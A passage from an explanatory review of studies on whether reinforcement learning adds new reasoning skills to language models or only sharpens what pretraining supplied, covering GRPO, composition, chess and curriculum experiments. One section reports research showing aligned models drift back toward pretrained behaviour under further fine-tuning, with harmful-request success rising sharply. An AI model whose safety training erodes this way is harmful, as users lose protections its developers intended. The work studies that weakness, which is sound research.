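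A program compared every rewrite with the rules and classified it as a single rule, a macro, a parallel contraction or a "spurious" rewrite that no combination of rules could justify. Early in training, successful solutions consisted mostly of single rules. Macros began to spread around iteration 5,000 and outnumbered single rules by about iteration 12,500. Parallel contractions spread later. By the end, most of the macros in the model's solutions had already appeared at earlier checkpoints. The model had therefore acquired procedures that it reused on new problems, much as mathematicians reuse a lemma without proving it again.

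The hard levels are hard only because of the token limit. With more tokens, the pretrained model might have solved some of them one rule at a time. The experiment shows that rewards can teach a model to compress known steps, which matters whenever a full derivation would be too long. It doesn't show a model finding a rule it had never seen.

### Why imitation keeps bad shortcuts

Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, in which the model attempts the same problems and trains only on its successful attempts. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but then levelled off, and GRPO overtook it. GRPO's lead was largest on the hardest problems.

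Trying more shortcuts doesn't seem to fully explain how GRPO differed, because the model trained by imitation also wrote plenty of them, most of them spurious. Some of these ended up in successful attempts because the check ignored illegal steps, and imitation copies a successful attempt in full, including any illegal steps it contains.

GRPO also learns from failures. Suppose that n of the G attempts at a problem are correct, and that some shortcut appears in k⁺ of the correct attempts and k⁻ of the wrong ones. Adding up the advantages of all the attempts that contain the shortcut gives a positive number multiplied by

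k⁺ / n − k⁻ / (G − n)

GRPO makes a shortcut more common if a larger share of correct attempts than of wrong attempts contain it, and rarer if a smaller share do.

In the earlier example of a group of eight attempts, two of them correct, an illegal shortcut that appears in one correct attempt and four wrong ones receives a total advantage of about −0.6 (1.73 − 4 × 0.58). GRPO therefore discourages the shortcut, whereas rejection fine-tuning would copy it. A valid macro that appears in both correct attempts and one wrong one receives about +2.9.

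The formula leaves out GRPO's limits on the size of each change. It also measures only association, so an illegal shortcut that usually led to the right answer would spread under GRPO too. Abdulsalam and colleagues also show that with unlimited attempts and very small updates, imitation would push the model in the same direction as the rewards do. They attribute the gap to real training, which uses small groups of attempts and repeatedly copies the chance patterns in them.

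### The same experiment with a pretrained language model

A model trained only on an invented language could have memorised particular strings such as bae → a. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on simplifying logic circuits. A circuit is a list of gates that each combine true or false values. The gate written ⊕ gives "true" when its two inputs differ, so Y ⊕ Y is always false. Simplifying A ⊕ (B ⊕ B) one gate at a time takes two steps, first replacing B ⊕ B with "false" and then reducing A ⊕ false to A, while a macro replaces the whole expression with A in one step.

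Qwen3-4B's pretraining data probably included such simplifications, so the researchers replaced the gate names with meaningless tokens. They used SFT to teach the model what each token did and how to remove one gate at a time, without showing it any of the macros they later looked for. Then they applied GRPO with a limit of 128 tokens.

Before GRPO, the model solved 39 of the 40 test circuits for which a gate-by-gate solution fitted within the limit. It rarely solved longer ones, even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, with at most 16 attempts per circuit, it solved 27 of the 40 circuits that were one step over the limit, 20 that were two steps over, 6 that were three steps over and 4 that were four steps over. All of these solutions used at least one valid macro, and none of the model's successes depended on an illegal step.

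The names of the variables changed from problem to problem, so memorised strings can't explain the result. A further check was to look at which simplifications the model used correctly in the test, as a share of the circuits where each one applied. SFT had demonstrated none of the four:

| Simplification (∧ is "and", ∨ is "or", ¬ is "not") | Needed during GRPO training | Correct uses |
|---|---|---|
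| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X ∧ (Y ⊕ ¬Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X ∧ Y) ∨ X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

The model extended what it had learned to X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y), where, as in the simplifications it had practised, an inner part with a constant value can be removed. It never used the last simplification, which works for a different reason. The new skill was more general than the training problems required, but it transferred only to a closely related simplification.

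Qwen3-4B could have learned a general tendency to skip steps from mathematical text, and renaming the gates wouldn't remove it. The model trained on the invented language had no such text to learn from. The two experiments are more convincing together than either is alone.

### Composing known functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether rewards can teach a model to combine functions it already knows individually. They wrote 25 short functions that change a string of characters and gave them uninformative names, so a model can't guess the answer from the names. For instance, func_16 removes repeated neighbouring letters, and func_15 puts marks around every character. A model has to apply the functions in the right order. Applying func_16 to "abb" and then func_15 gives «a»«b», but the opposite order gives «a»«b»«b» because the marks separate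 the two b's before func_16 can remove one.

Yuan and colleagues started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model. They first fine-tuned it on its own correct solutions for single functions, after removing the definitions from the prompts so that it had to memorize what each function did. Then they applied GRPO to problems that used only some of the functions and tested the model on combinations of the others.

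When GRPO used only single-function problems, the model's accuracy reached about 90% on single functions but stayed below 25% on pairs and close to zero on combinations of three or more. When the problems included pairs, accuracy rose from about 5% to about 30% on combinations of three and from about 1% to about 15% on combinations of four, although the model had never been trained on combinations that long.

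As in the rewriting experiment, imitation did much worse than reinforcement learning. A model that repeatedly learned from its own correct solutions to the same pairs reached 15% on new pairs, compared with 64% for the GRPO model. On combinations of three, it never exceeded 2.6%, while the GRPO model reached 27%.

Yuan and colleagues also compared pass@k before and after training. On single functions and pairs, the trained model's lead shrank with more attempts, the pattern Yue and colleagues had found. On longer combinations, the lead grew with more attempts. For combinations of five functions, it was 4 percentage points with one attempt and about 25 points with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues conclude that tests do not reveal new skills if the base model can already solve the problems with enough attempts, because there is little left to gain. Averaging results over easy and hard problems can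 also hide new skills.

GRPO on pairs also changed the kinds of errors the models made. On combinations of three functions, models without this training ignored the combination in more than half of their answers. After the training, this mistake disappeared, and most of the remaining errors came from getting a single function wrong while combining the functions correctly.

The skill carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Yuan and colleagues taught a model the basic skills for both tasks and then trained it with GRPO only on the string functions. Its accuracy on Countdown puzzles with three numbers rose from about 17% to 35%. A model without the basic Countdown skills failed completely, so the ability to combine steps helped only where the model already knew the steps. On puzzles with four numbers, the first model reached only about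 6%.

Abdulsalam and colleagues object that a large pretrained model may already have had a general ability to combine functions, which GRPO might only have strengthened. They also note that this test checks the final string, while theirs checks each step.

### Disagreement about when composition appears

Several studies agree that practising skills separately isn't enough to teach models to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on mathematical skills that they had practised with reinforcement learning, but nearly always failed when a problem required two of them together. Yuan and colleagues reply that nothing in that training rewarded combining skills. Their own model failed in the same way when it practised only single functions. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on separate skills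 transfers poorly to combined tasks, although practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills.

Researchers disagree more about what happens when the training problems do require combinations. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown and drew each solution as a tree showing which calculations feed into which. The models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had practised on and used tree shapes that had not appeared in training. They learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and remained unreliable on some lopsided ones. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, found the opposite on a programming task with models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. In their experiments, the ability to combine steps came from a few SFT examples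 that no shortcut could solve, and reinforcement learning preserved it without extending it to deeper combinations.

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) tested whether a model would discover a method it had not been taught. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic in an 11-number system with scrambled symbols. Some problems required finding the result of several operations on a starting number, and others required finding the starting number from the result. One model learned only to work forwards from the start, another learned only to work backwards from the result, and a third saw examples of both methods. They then trained the models with GRPO on longer problems, with six to nine operations instead of two to five.

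The third model soon passed 95%, because it learned to use the forward method on one type of problem and the backward method on the other. The forward-only model levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only model at about 50%. Neither discovered the other method, although doing so would have earned it many more rewards. All three got better at applying the methods they already had over more operations.

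This is strong evidence against the idea that models will invent whatever method the rewards favour, at least in a small model trained for 500 to 1,000 steps. Longer training might have changed the result. In the rewriting experiment, macros spread only after thousands of iterations, though the two studies' steps aren't directly comparable. The results fit with those of Yuan and colleagues if joining known steps into a longer chain is easier for a model than replacing its method. Ma and Anand's result is harder to reconcile with that of Yuan and colleagues, whose model learned to combine functions without any SFT examples of combinations.

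### Longer training and problems that no attempt solves

Results on artificial tasks don't show whether reinforcement learning also builds new strategies in ordinary mathematics. NVIDIA's *ProRL* (2025) is the best-known argument that it does. According to Abdulsalam and colleagues' summary, *ProRL* claims that prolonged reinforcement learning can let a model solve some problems that the base model fails even under extensive sampling. Wu and colleagues' test of a later ProRL model supports this claim, but the model's losses outnumbered its gains, so its coverage did not grow overall.

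*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found the same mixture within a single training run. It tracked individual problems and reports that a noticeable share of those the model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable. Pass@256 didn't show this because the model stopped solving a larger number of other problems as training went on. In a separate run trained only on the hardest group of problems, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

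Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to make use of problems that the model fails in every attempt, from which it learns nothing under GRPO alone. Each of their three training rounds had the same steps:

1. The model made 256 attempts at each training problem, which sorted the problems by how many attempts a first success took.
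2. A teacher model wrote structured solutions to between 20 and 43 problems at the edge of what the model could solve, including some it had never solved. The researchers fine-tuned the model on these solutions.
3. GRPO followed, on a range of problems that matched the model's current ability.

Cai and colleagues applied this to five models, at least three of which had already been through more than pretraining. They tested them on two years of AIME and on MATH500. Average pass@256 was 9.8 percentage points above the starting models', while ordinary RLVR left it 0.5 points below. By the paper's count, there were 538 cases in which a starting model had failed a test problem in all 256 attempts, and the curriculum solved 226 of them. Since 350 unsolved cases remained at the end, the models must also have lost 38 that they could solve before. (These totals are approximate. For one model, the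 paper's own percentages imply 53 unsolved problems at the start, not the 86 it counts.)

Chance alone would not produce gains so much larger than losses, but the teacher's solutions might account for the gains without the rewards. Cai and colleagues did not test a version without GRPO. Twenty examples are very few, but they came from the problems where outside help should matter most.

The starting scores are also suspiciously low. Qwen3-8B solved 23.3% of the AIME 2024 problems and 12.2% of the AIME 2025 problems within 256 attempts, but *What RL Brings to Reasoning* measured 68.3% for the same model on a larger set of AIME problems. A tight length limit or a strict answer format could explain the difference, in which case part of the improvement would come from finishing within the limit or formatting answers correctly. Ordinary RLVR, without a teacher, raised the model's AIME 2025 score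 from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly more than the curriculum did.

### A trillion-parameter run

Most of these experiments used models with no more than a few tens of billions of parameters. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model with a trillion parameters, of which about 63 billion are active at a time. A base model seldom writes long derivations, so they used a variant of GRPO that strengthens rare tokens more aggressively. After this first stage, the model scored 84.2% on AIME 2026 with one attempt. Further stages, including fine-tuning on shortened versions of its own solutions, raised the score to more than 92%.

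Tang and colleagues found that during early training, pass@1024 rose and then levelled off, while first-try accuracy kept climbing. They interpret this as a discovery phase, in which the model gains access to new reasoning patterns, followed by a sharpening phase, in which it uses them more reliably. If they are right, each side of the dispute describes part of the same process, and a comparison between two late checkpoints would show only the sharpening.

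The rise in pass@1024 has other possible explanations. The model was learning to put its answer in the required format, and the researchers repeatedly doubled the permitted length of its responses, from about 4,000 tokens to about 64,000. Either change could have let the model solve more problems without a new method. Tang and colleagues do not inspect the solutions to the newly solved problems, as Abdulsalam and colleagues did with their rewrites.

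Model size made a clear difference. With the same first-stage training, the trillion-parameter model reached 89% on AIME 2024 after 3,600 steps, while a 104-billion-parameter model reached 72% after 5,200 steps. The smaller model also needed a specially designed reward to learn to structure its work and check its answers, which the larger model learned without one.

Yet Tang and colleagues don't think reinforcement learning can go beyond what pretraining supplies. They describe the new patterns as "dormant" in the base model and call the base model's knowledge a "rigid upper bound". They argue that a proof technique missing from the pretraining text would stay missing after any amount of reinforcement learning. Their discovery phase is therefore weaker evidence for new strategies than its name suggests.

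### Whether the ingredients were already there

A sceptic can accept all of these results and still say that the base model already had the ingredients for the new strategies. In some experiments, it could already solve the problems. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a model answered wrongly before reinforcement learning and correctly afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each, so the improvement on problems like these can be explained without supposing that training built new strategies.

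The hardest levels of the rewriting task are different because the pretrained model never produced a complete solution to them. Suppose a problem requires three macros, and the base model writes each one time in 100 when it is needed. It would write all three about once in a million attempts. If training on easier problems rewards each macro separately until the model uses it 80% of the time, the success rate on the hard problem becomes 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. Each macro has only become more probable, as the selection view describes, but the complete solution has become likely without ever being rewarded.

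Much of the disagreement is thus about whether to count single steps or whole solutions. In this example, training selects among steps the base model can already produce and builds whole solutions from them. For someone who wants to know what a trained model might be able to do, the whole solution usually matters more, because a user can't get it from the base model with a reasonable amount of compute.

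The pretraining text limits which strategies reinforcement learning can build. Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated their pretraining with different amounts of contraction in the text. When contractions were rare, macros never became established. In another version, contractions were as common as in a successful run but followed one another less often, and the model again made little progress. It apparently had to see sequences of contractions before it could learn to compress them.

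*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reached a similar conclusion from experiments with controlled training data. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 above the base model's only when pretraining had not covered the task heavily and the practice problems were at the edge of the model's ability. Pretraining often covers the tasks in standard mathematics and programming tests heavily, which may be why studies that use these tests tend to find sharpening, while studies of artificial tasks tend to find new skills.

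### The argument from open mathematical problems

Supporters of this view can also point to OpenAI's manuscripts of October 2026, which contain solutions that one of its frontier models found to open mathematical problems. A model can't have copied the whole solution to an open problem from its training text, so the system as a whole must be able to combine known ideas in new ways.

A system's success at mathematical proofs doesn't show which stage of training supplied the ability. Pretraining on a vast amount of mathematics might have made the solutions possible, and reinforcement learning might then have made them likely enough to find. Reinforcement learning might instead have taught the model to combine techniques in ways the base model never would, or both stages might have been necessary. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to give the base model the same problems,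 the same tools and a comparable number of attempts, then check its proofs as carefully as the finished system's. Without a published comparison of this kind, nobody can credit the results to either stage alone.

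## The view that the base model sets how much reinforcement learning can add

A third group of researchers thinks that reinforcement learning can add something, but how much depends on what the model learned beforehand. On this view, the two earlier positions may both be right, but about different models. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* found that the effects of reinforcement learning depended on the checkpoint at which it began. In the rewriting experiment by Abdulsalam and colleagues, macros never became established when contractions were rare in the pretraining text.

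To test this view, researchers have to vary the pretraining and keep the later stages the same. Training dozens of large language models this way would cost too much, so the most thorough study uses chess.

### A chess player trained like a language model

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch on chess moves instead of text. Each move takes four tokens: the piece, its square, its destination and a flag for special events such as check. In pretraining, the models learned to predict the next token in games people had played on the website Lichess. The models came in ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, and the longest pretraining run covered about 52 billion tokens.

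SFT then taught the models to work on chess puzzles by writing out several possible continuations, in a chain of thought made up entirely of moves, before committing to one. Finally, GRPO gave a reward of 1 if the model found every move of a puzzle's only solution, and 0 otherwise.

The researchers applied reinforcement learning to four of the sizes (20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters), starting from checkpoints with different amounts of pretraining. This gave 36 combinations, which they tested on 1,160 new puzzles at four levels of difficulty.

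### Predicting the result from the pretraining

Pretraining loss measures how poorly a model predicts the next token in games it has not seen. Models with lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles on the first try after reinforcement learning. The rank correlation between the two was 0.93 at the lowest level of reinforcement learning compute and 0.99 at the highest. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the models from best to worst by loss and by score gave the same order.

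To describe how scores grow during training, Shen and colleagues fitted a straight line to each run:

R(C) = R_ref + B · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

R(C) is the first-try success rate after C arithmetic operations of reinforcement learning, and R_ref is the rate at a fixed reference amount of compute, C_ref. The slope B is the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. If B is 4 percentage points, a model that solves 30% of the puzzles will solve 34% after ten times as much reinforcement learning and 38% after a hundred times as much.

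Longer pretraining gives a model a better start and makes it improve faster, because pretraining affects both parts of the formula. R_ref depends on pretraining loss, while B grows with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens (correlation 0.84) and, more weakly, with model size. On the two harder levels of puzzles, pretraining on ten times as many tokens raised B by a little under 2 percentage points. In the example, a model of the same size with ten times the pretraining would gain almost 6 points from each tenfold increase instead of 4.

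For the smallest models, the results at the highest compute level are projections. By the study's cost formula, training a 20-million-parameter model for 5,000 steps takes fewer than 10¹⁹ operations, but the highest level is 10²⁰. The main finding doesn't depend on these projections, because the correlation is already strong at levels that don't need them. When a model size was left out of the fit, predictions for it were usually off by less than 2 percentage points, but they were off by nearly 5 for the 680-million-parameter model, which makes extrapolation to larger models uncertain.

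A linear trend cannot continue past a success rate of 100%, and most of the runs were too short to show where improvement would stop. Only the 20-million-parameter models were trained long enough to estimate a ceiling. The estimates ranged from 12% to 47% and were generally higher for better-pretrained checkpoints. This is the most direct evidence that the base model limits what reinforcement learning can reach, although it comes from ten runs with very small models.

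### Dividing a fixed budget

Developers with a fixed amount of compute must divide it between pretraining and reinforcement learning. A token of reinforcement learning takes about ten operations per parameter by the study's accounting, compared with six for a token of pretraining. Both stages update the model, but reinforcement learning also requires the model to generate each attempt and a reference copy to score it.

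With small budgets, nearly all the compute should go to pretraining. Switching to reinforcement learning early leaves more compute for it, but not enough to make up for a weaker base model. As the budget grows, extra pretraining helps less, and the best share for reinforcement learning rises. For the 20-million-parameter model, that share rose from 5% to 32%. In the fitted formula, it also rises across model sizes, from about 20% at the budget where the 50-million-parameter model is the best choice to about 28% at the budget where the 680-million-parameter model is.

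These shares apply to first-try success. With 16 attempts per puzzle, reinforcement learning helped the smallest model, mostly at the start of training, but the larger models' scores stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly. More pretraining often raised those scores more than reinforcement learning did. A developer who wants wide coverage over many attempts should devote a larger share to pretraining than one who only wants a good first answer.

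### Easy and hard puzzles

A chess position has few enough legal moves that researchers can track the probability of each one. Shen and colleagues did this for a 50-million-parameter model during 750 steps of reinforcement learning. On easy puzzles, the correct move was usually already among the model's three most probable moves, and it became more probable. On harder puzzles, training sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the top three, but more often it strengthened wrong moves that were already probable and left the correct move outside the top three. These opposite effects help explain why scores with 16 attempts hardly changed.

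Raising every move's probability to the same power and rescaling the results accounts for at most 17% of the difference between the model's preferences before and after reinforcement learning, so the effect of the rewards varied greatly from one position to another. This rule can sharpen the model's preferences but never changes the order of the moves. With a power of 2, for instance, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become about 78%, 20% and 2%.

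Shen and colleagues describe the rare correct moves as nearly absent before training, but a move with a probability of 4% has about a 28% chance of appearing at least once in a group of eight attempts. GRPO could therefore have rewarded it directly, as the selection view predicts. The result is evidence against uniform sharpening, but it doesn't show that the model learned moves it had almost never tried. Training also made the written analysis broader but not deeper, and the model still struggled to find long solutions.

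### Whether the pattern holds outside chess

Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with text. They pretrained a language model with about a billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematics, and saved 14 checkpoints along the way. Each checkpoint then went through the same SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. As in chess, a lower pretraining loss predicted higher scores after reinforcement learning, and checkpoints that had seen more tokens improved faster. They tested only one model size and measured only first-try success, so the experiment doesn't show whether the budget shares or the pass@16 results also hold for text.

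Both experiments compared models trained on the same kind of data. When the data differ, loss may be a poor guide. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) added a midtraining stage of 500 billion tokens, mostly software projects and their histories, to a 30-billion-parameter NVIDIA model. After identical SFT, the model with midtraining solved 64.5% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, compared with 60.7% for the model without it. But measurements on the base models, including how well the models predicted unseen code, did not reliably predict which data would give the best results after SFT. The study stopped before reinforcement learning, so it is evidence about how useful loss is as a forecast more than about what the rewards add.

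### How likely the first success has to be

Another way to measure what a base model supplies is the probability that it already succeeds. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, varied this probability directly. They rewarded models for producing one particular film quote and compared unmodified models with versions that had first been fine-tuned on the quote:

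| Model | Unmodified: before → after reinforcement learning | Fine-tuned on the quote: before → after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% → 0.00% | 42.8% → 100.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% → 99.9% | 28.75% → 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% → 10.0% | 14.04% → 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% → 0.71% | 7.96% → 92.5% |

A third version of each model, trained to avoid the quote, never produced it before or after reinforcement learning. Starting probability mattered more than size here, since the largest unmodified model learned nothing while a smaller one reached 99.9%. In a group of eight attempts, a starting probability of 3.52% gives about a 25% chance of at least one success, while 0.31% gives about 2%.

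The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, on a single AIME problem, which asks for the number of integer pairs that satisfy an equation. The model's initial success rate was 3.9%. Training with a reward only for the correct answer raised it to 10.2%, while training with partial credit for five intermediate results, as judged by another language model, raised it to 92.2%.

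Clay and colleagues conclude that the limits Yue and colleagues found come from sparse rewards, which an attempt earns only by being completely right, and that a denser reward can teach behaviour with almost no support in the base model. Their results support the first claim better than the second. A success rate of 3.9% is well above negligible, and when they trained a version of the model to avoid the correct answer, partial credit never raised its success rate above zero, although it relearned some intermediate steps. The partial credit also gave the model information about how to solve this particular problem, and developers rarely have such information for thousands of problems.

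The experiments don't show a universal threshold either. With a sparse reward, performance on the quote rose from 3.5% to near-perfect, but performance on the mathematics problem rose from 3.9% to only 10.2%.

An experiment with random rewards shows how much the results of reinforcement learning can depend on the base model. Clay and colleagues scored models' attempts at random, regardless of correctness. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still improved on mathematics tests after training on a narrow set of mathematics problems. A fine-tuned Olmo 3 model, trained in a similar way on 100 mathematics problems, fell from 86% to about 32% on grade-school word problems. Their explanation is that a model produces its most probable answers most often, so random rewards strengthen those answers more than others, which helps if those answers are usually right. With a broad range of prompts instead, the Qwen model gained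 little on one test and got worse on another.

### When a model has the skills but never combines them

A model might be able to perform every step of a solution and still never produce the whole solution. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) therefore proposes measuring, before reinforcement learning, how often the model produces a complete solution and how reliably it performs each step when asked for that step alone. If it does well on both, the rewards can make the solutions it already produces more frequent. A model that can perform the steps but hardly ever completes a solution needs help combining them, and one that lacks a step probably needs more training on examples first.

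Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. F turns 12345 into 23451, and G then turns that into 53451. The test problems required two to four operations, with at least one of each kind. Qu fine-tuned three small models on different examples and then gave every version the same 150 steps of GRPO. First-try success on new problems changed as follows:

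| Examples used in SFT | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 combinations | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G separately, then 100 combinations | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F and G separately, then 300 combinations | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

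After SFT on F and G separately, all three models performed each operation almost perfectly. Two of them still learned nothing from the rewards, because they never produced a complete solution that could earn one. A hundred examples combining F and G were enough for those two to start learning from the rewards.

Gemma, the exception, solved none of the test problems in 64 attempts each before reinforcement learning, yet reached 47.6% afterward. Qu found that before reinforcement learning, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those few successes were apparently enough to start learning. Researchers who look only at test problems could therefore conclude that a skill is out of reach when the model already solves enough training problems to begin learning it.

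The models that learned G only within combinations complicate the proposal. They almost always failed when asked to perform G alone, but they used it correctly in some complete solutions and improved considerably when trained with rewards. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't show that testing the steps separately predicts anything that the rate of complete solutions doesn't.

These results may also explain part of the disagreement about composition. In the experiments of Yuan and colleagues, the model could already solve some pairs of functions without practising pairs, so GRPO had successes to reward. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found a case more like Qu's two Qwen models in a second experiment with their 11-number system, where they chained several small problems so that each answer fed into the next. If SFT had included chains of two, reinforcement learning improved the model on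 chains of three to five. Otherwise it brought no improvement, even though the model had learned to solve the problems separately.

### Having more than one method to choose from

The main experiment of Krishnamurthy and colleagues shows why a single score can hide what matters in a starting model. After SFT, their forward-only, backward-only and mixed models all solved about 80% of the easier problems (two to five operations). On the harder ones (six to nine), their scores depended on both the methods they knew and the problems they practised on:

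| Methods taught in SFT | Harder problems solved before reinforcement learning | After practice on easier problems | After practice on harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Forward only | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Both | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

The mixed model initially picked a method at random, but after only about 40 steps it started matching method to problem, which accounts for most of its improvement. Its accuracy in carrying out each method then improved more slowly, and this required harder practice problems. With easier ones, the mixed model learned to choose between its methods but gained much less, and the two single-method models got worse on the harder test.

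When the researchers made 75% or 90% of the practice problems suit the forward method, the share of the model's solutions that used the method was about the same as the share of problems that suited it. The model had learned when forward reasoning worked, though someone who counted only methods might conclude that the rewards had made it prefer forward reasoning. Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest that the growing use of habits such as backtracking in DeepSeek-R1 could have a similar cause.

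Their results imply that developers should teach a variety of methods before reinforcement learning, even if this does not raise the model's score at that point. Qu makes a related point, citing work in which checkpoints that scored higher after SFT sometimes ended up weaker after the same reinforcement learning.

### Why training tends to stay close to the starting model

These studies show that the base model's influence lasts, but they don't fully explain why. In 2025, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal proposed that, among the many models that could succeed at a new task, on-policy reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the model it started from. They called this principle RL's Razor and used it to explain why reinforcement learning damages a model's other skills less than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does.

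The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For texts y that the trained model writes, it is

KL = average of log [ P_trained(y) / P_start(y) ]

The divergence is zero if every text has the same probability under both models. It is large if the trained model often generates texts that the starting model would almost never generate.

Suppose a starting model solves a problem by algebra in 8% of its attempts and by geometry in 2%, and fails in the other 90%. A trained model that always succeeds and keeps the four-to-one ratio of algebra to geometry has a divergence from the starting model of log 10, or about 2.3. The divergence is about 2.5 for a model that always uses algebra and about 3.9 for one that always uses geometry. It would be about 11.5 for a model that always uses a method found in one of every 100,000 of the starting model's attempts. All four trained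 models would earn the maximum reward, but the first is the closest to the starting model. The ideal selection that Wu and colleagues worked out approaches this first model as the reward becomes stronger, because it multiplies the probability of every correct solution by the same factor.

On-policy training favours solutions close to what the model already does, because most of the model's own attempts follow its existing habits. SFT examples may move it towards a method it would hardly ever have chosen. Clay and colleagues add that GRPO's usual penalty on the KL divergence makes training mostly redistribute probability among things the model could already write. The penalty can't be the whole explanation for the base model's influence, because Shen and colleagues' mathematics experiment had no such penalty and its results still depended strongly on pretraining.

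A small divergence doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its variety of methods. In the example, dropping geometry entirely raises the divergence only from 2.3 to 2.5. A small divergence also doesn't rule out large changes in behaviour. A model that turns a one-in-a-thousand solution into its usual answer has a divergence of about 6.9 on that problem, which is very little per token in a response of several thousand tokens. RL's Razor describes a tendency in training and doesn't set a limit on what a model can eventually learn.

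### Elasticity and the return to pretrained behaviour

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied alignment fine-tuning, which teaches a model to behave as its developers intend, for instance by refusing harmful requests. They claim that language models are "elastic", meaning that a pretrained model resists changes to its behaviour and, after alignment, moves back towards its pretrained behaviour when it is trained further.

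Ji and colleagues' theory treats a model as a program that compresses all its training data at once. If a small amount of new data disturbs the model, its fit to each older dataset worsens in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. With a thousand times more pretraining data than alignment data, the fit to the alignment data would worsen about a thousand times as much as the fit to the pretraining data. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further. The derivation relies on an assumption about how the data are distributed, which they list as the theory's main limitation.

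To test resistance, Ji and colleagues saved three successive checkpoints during SFT, collected responses from each, and trained each checkpoint on the others' responses. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's responses gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, although some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The loss could also be lower because the earlier checkpoints' responses were easier to predict, so this is fairly weak evidence of a pull towards pretraining.

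Their other experiment is more convincing. They trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on up to 2,000 examples of unsafe answers or negative reviews. Models trained on more of the first examples started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. The initial drop was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

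Later work looked for the training examples that cause this return. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned two aligned models on harmless instructions, comparing examples that called for large changes to the model with examples that called for moderate ones. The large-change examples left both models closer to their pretrained versions and damaged safety more. For the Qwen model, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 2.1% to 18.4% after training on these examples, and to 5.8% after training on the moderate ones. Bach and colleagues describe the results as consistent with elasticity, but the direction of the parameter changes gave only modest support for it.

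Both studies demonstrate elasticity only for alignment fine-tuning, and the chess results are a reason not to assume that it carries over to RLVR. If more pretraining simply made a model harder to change, well-pretrained chess models should have improved more slowly under reinforcement learning, but they improved faster. This may be because winning moves are common in human games, so the rewards strengthened something pretraining had already taught, whereas safety training often works against patterns in the pretraining text. Researchers could test for elasticity in reasoning models by giving an RLVR-trained model a little further training on unrelated text and measuring whether its solutions return towards those of its base model.

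## Whether the measurements support the claims made from them

The dispute rests largely on two kinds of test score. Researchers who think reinforcement learning only selects from what the base model can do cite pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, with k in the hundreds or thousands. The usual evidence that the training works is single-attempt accuracy. Both scores can mislead, because a model may reach a right answer by luck if it has enough attempts, and single-attempt accuracy can rise without any improvement in reasoning.

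### Luck over many attempts

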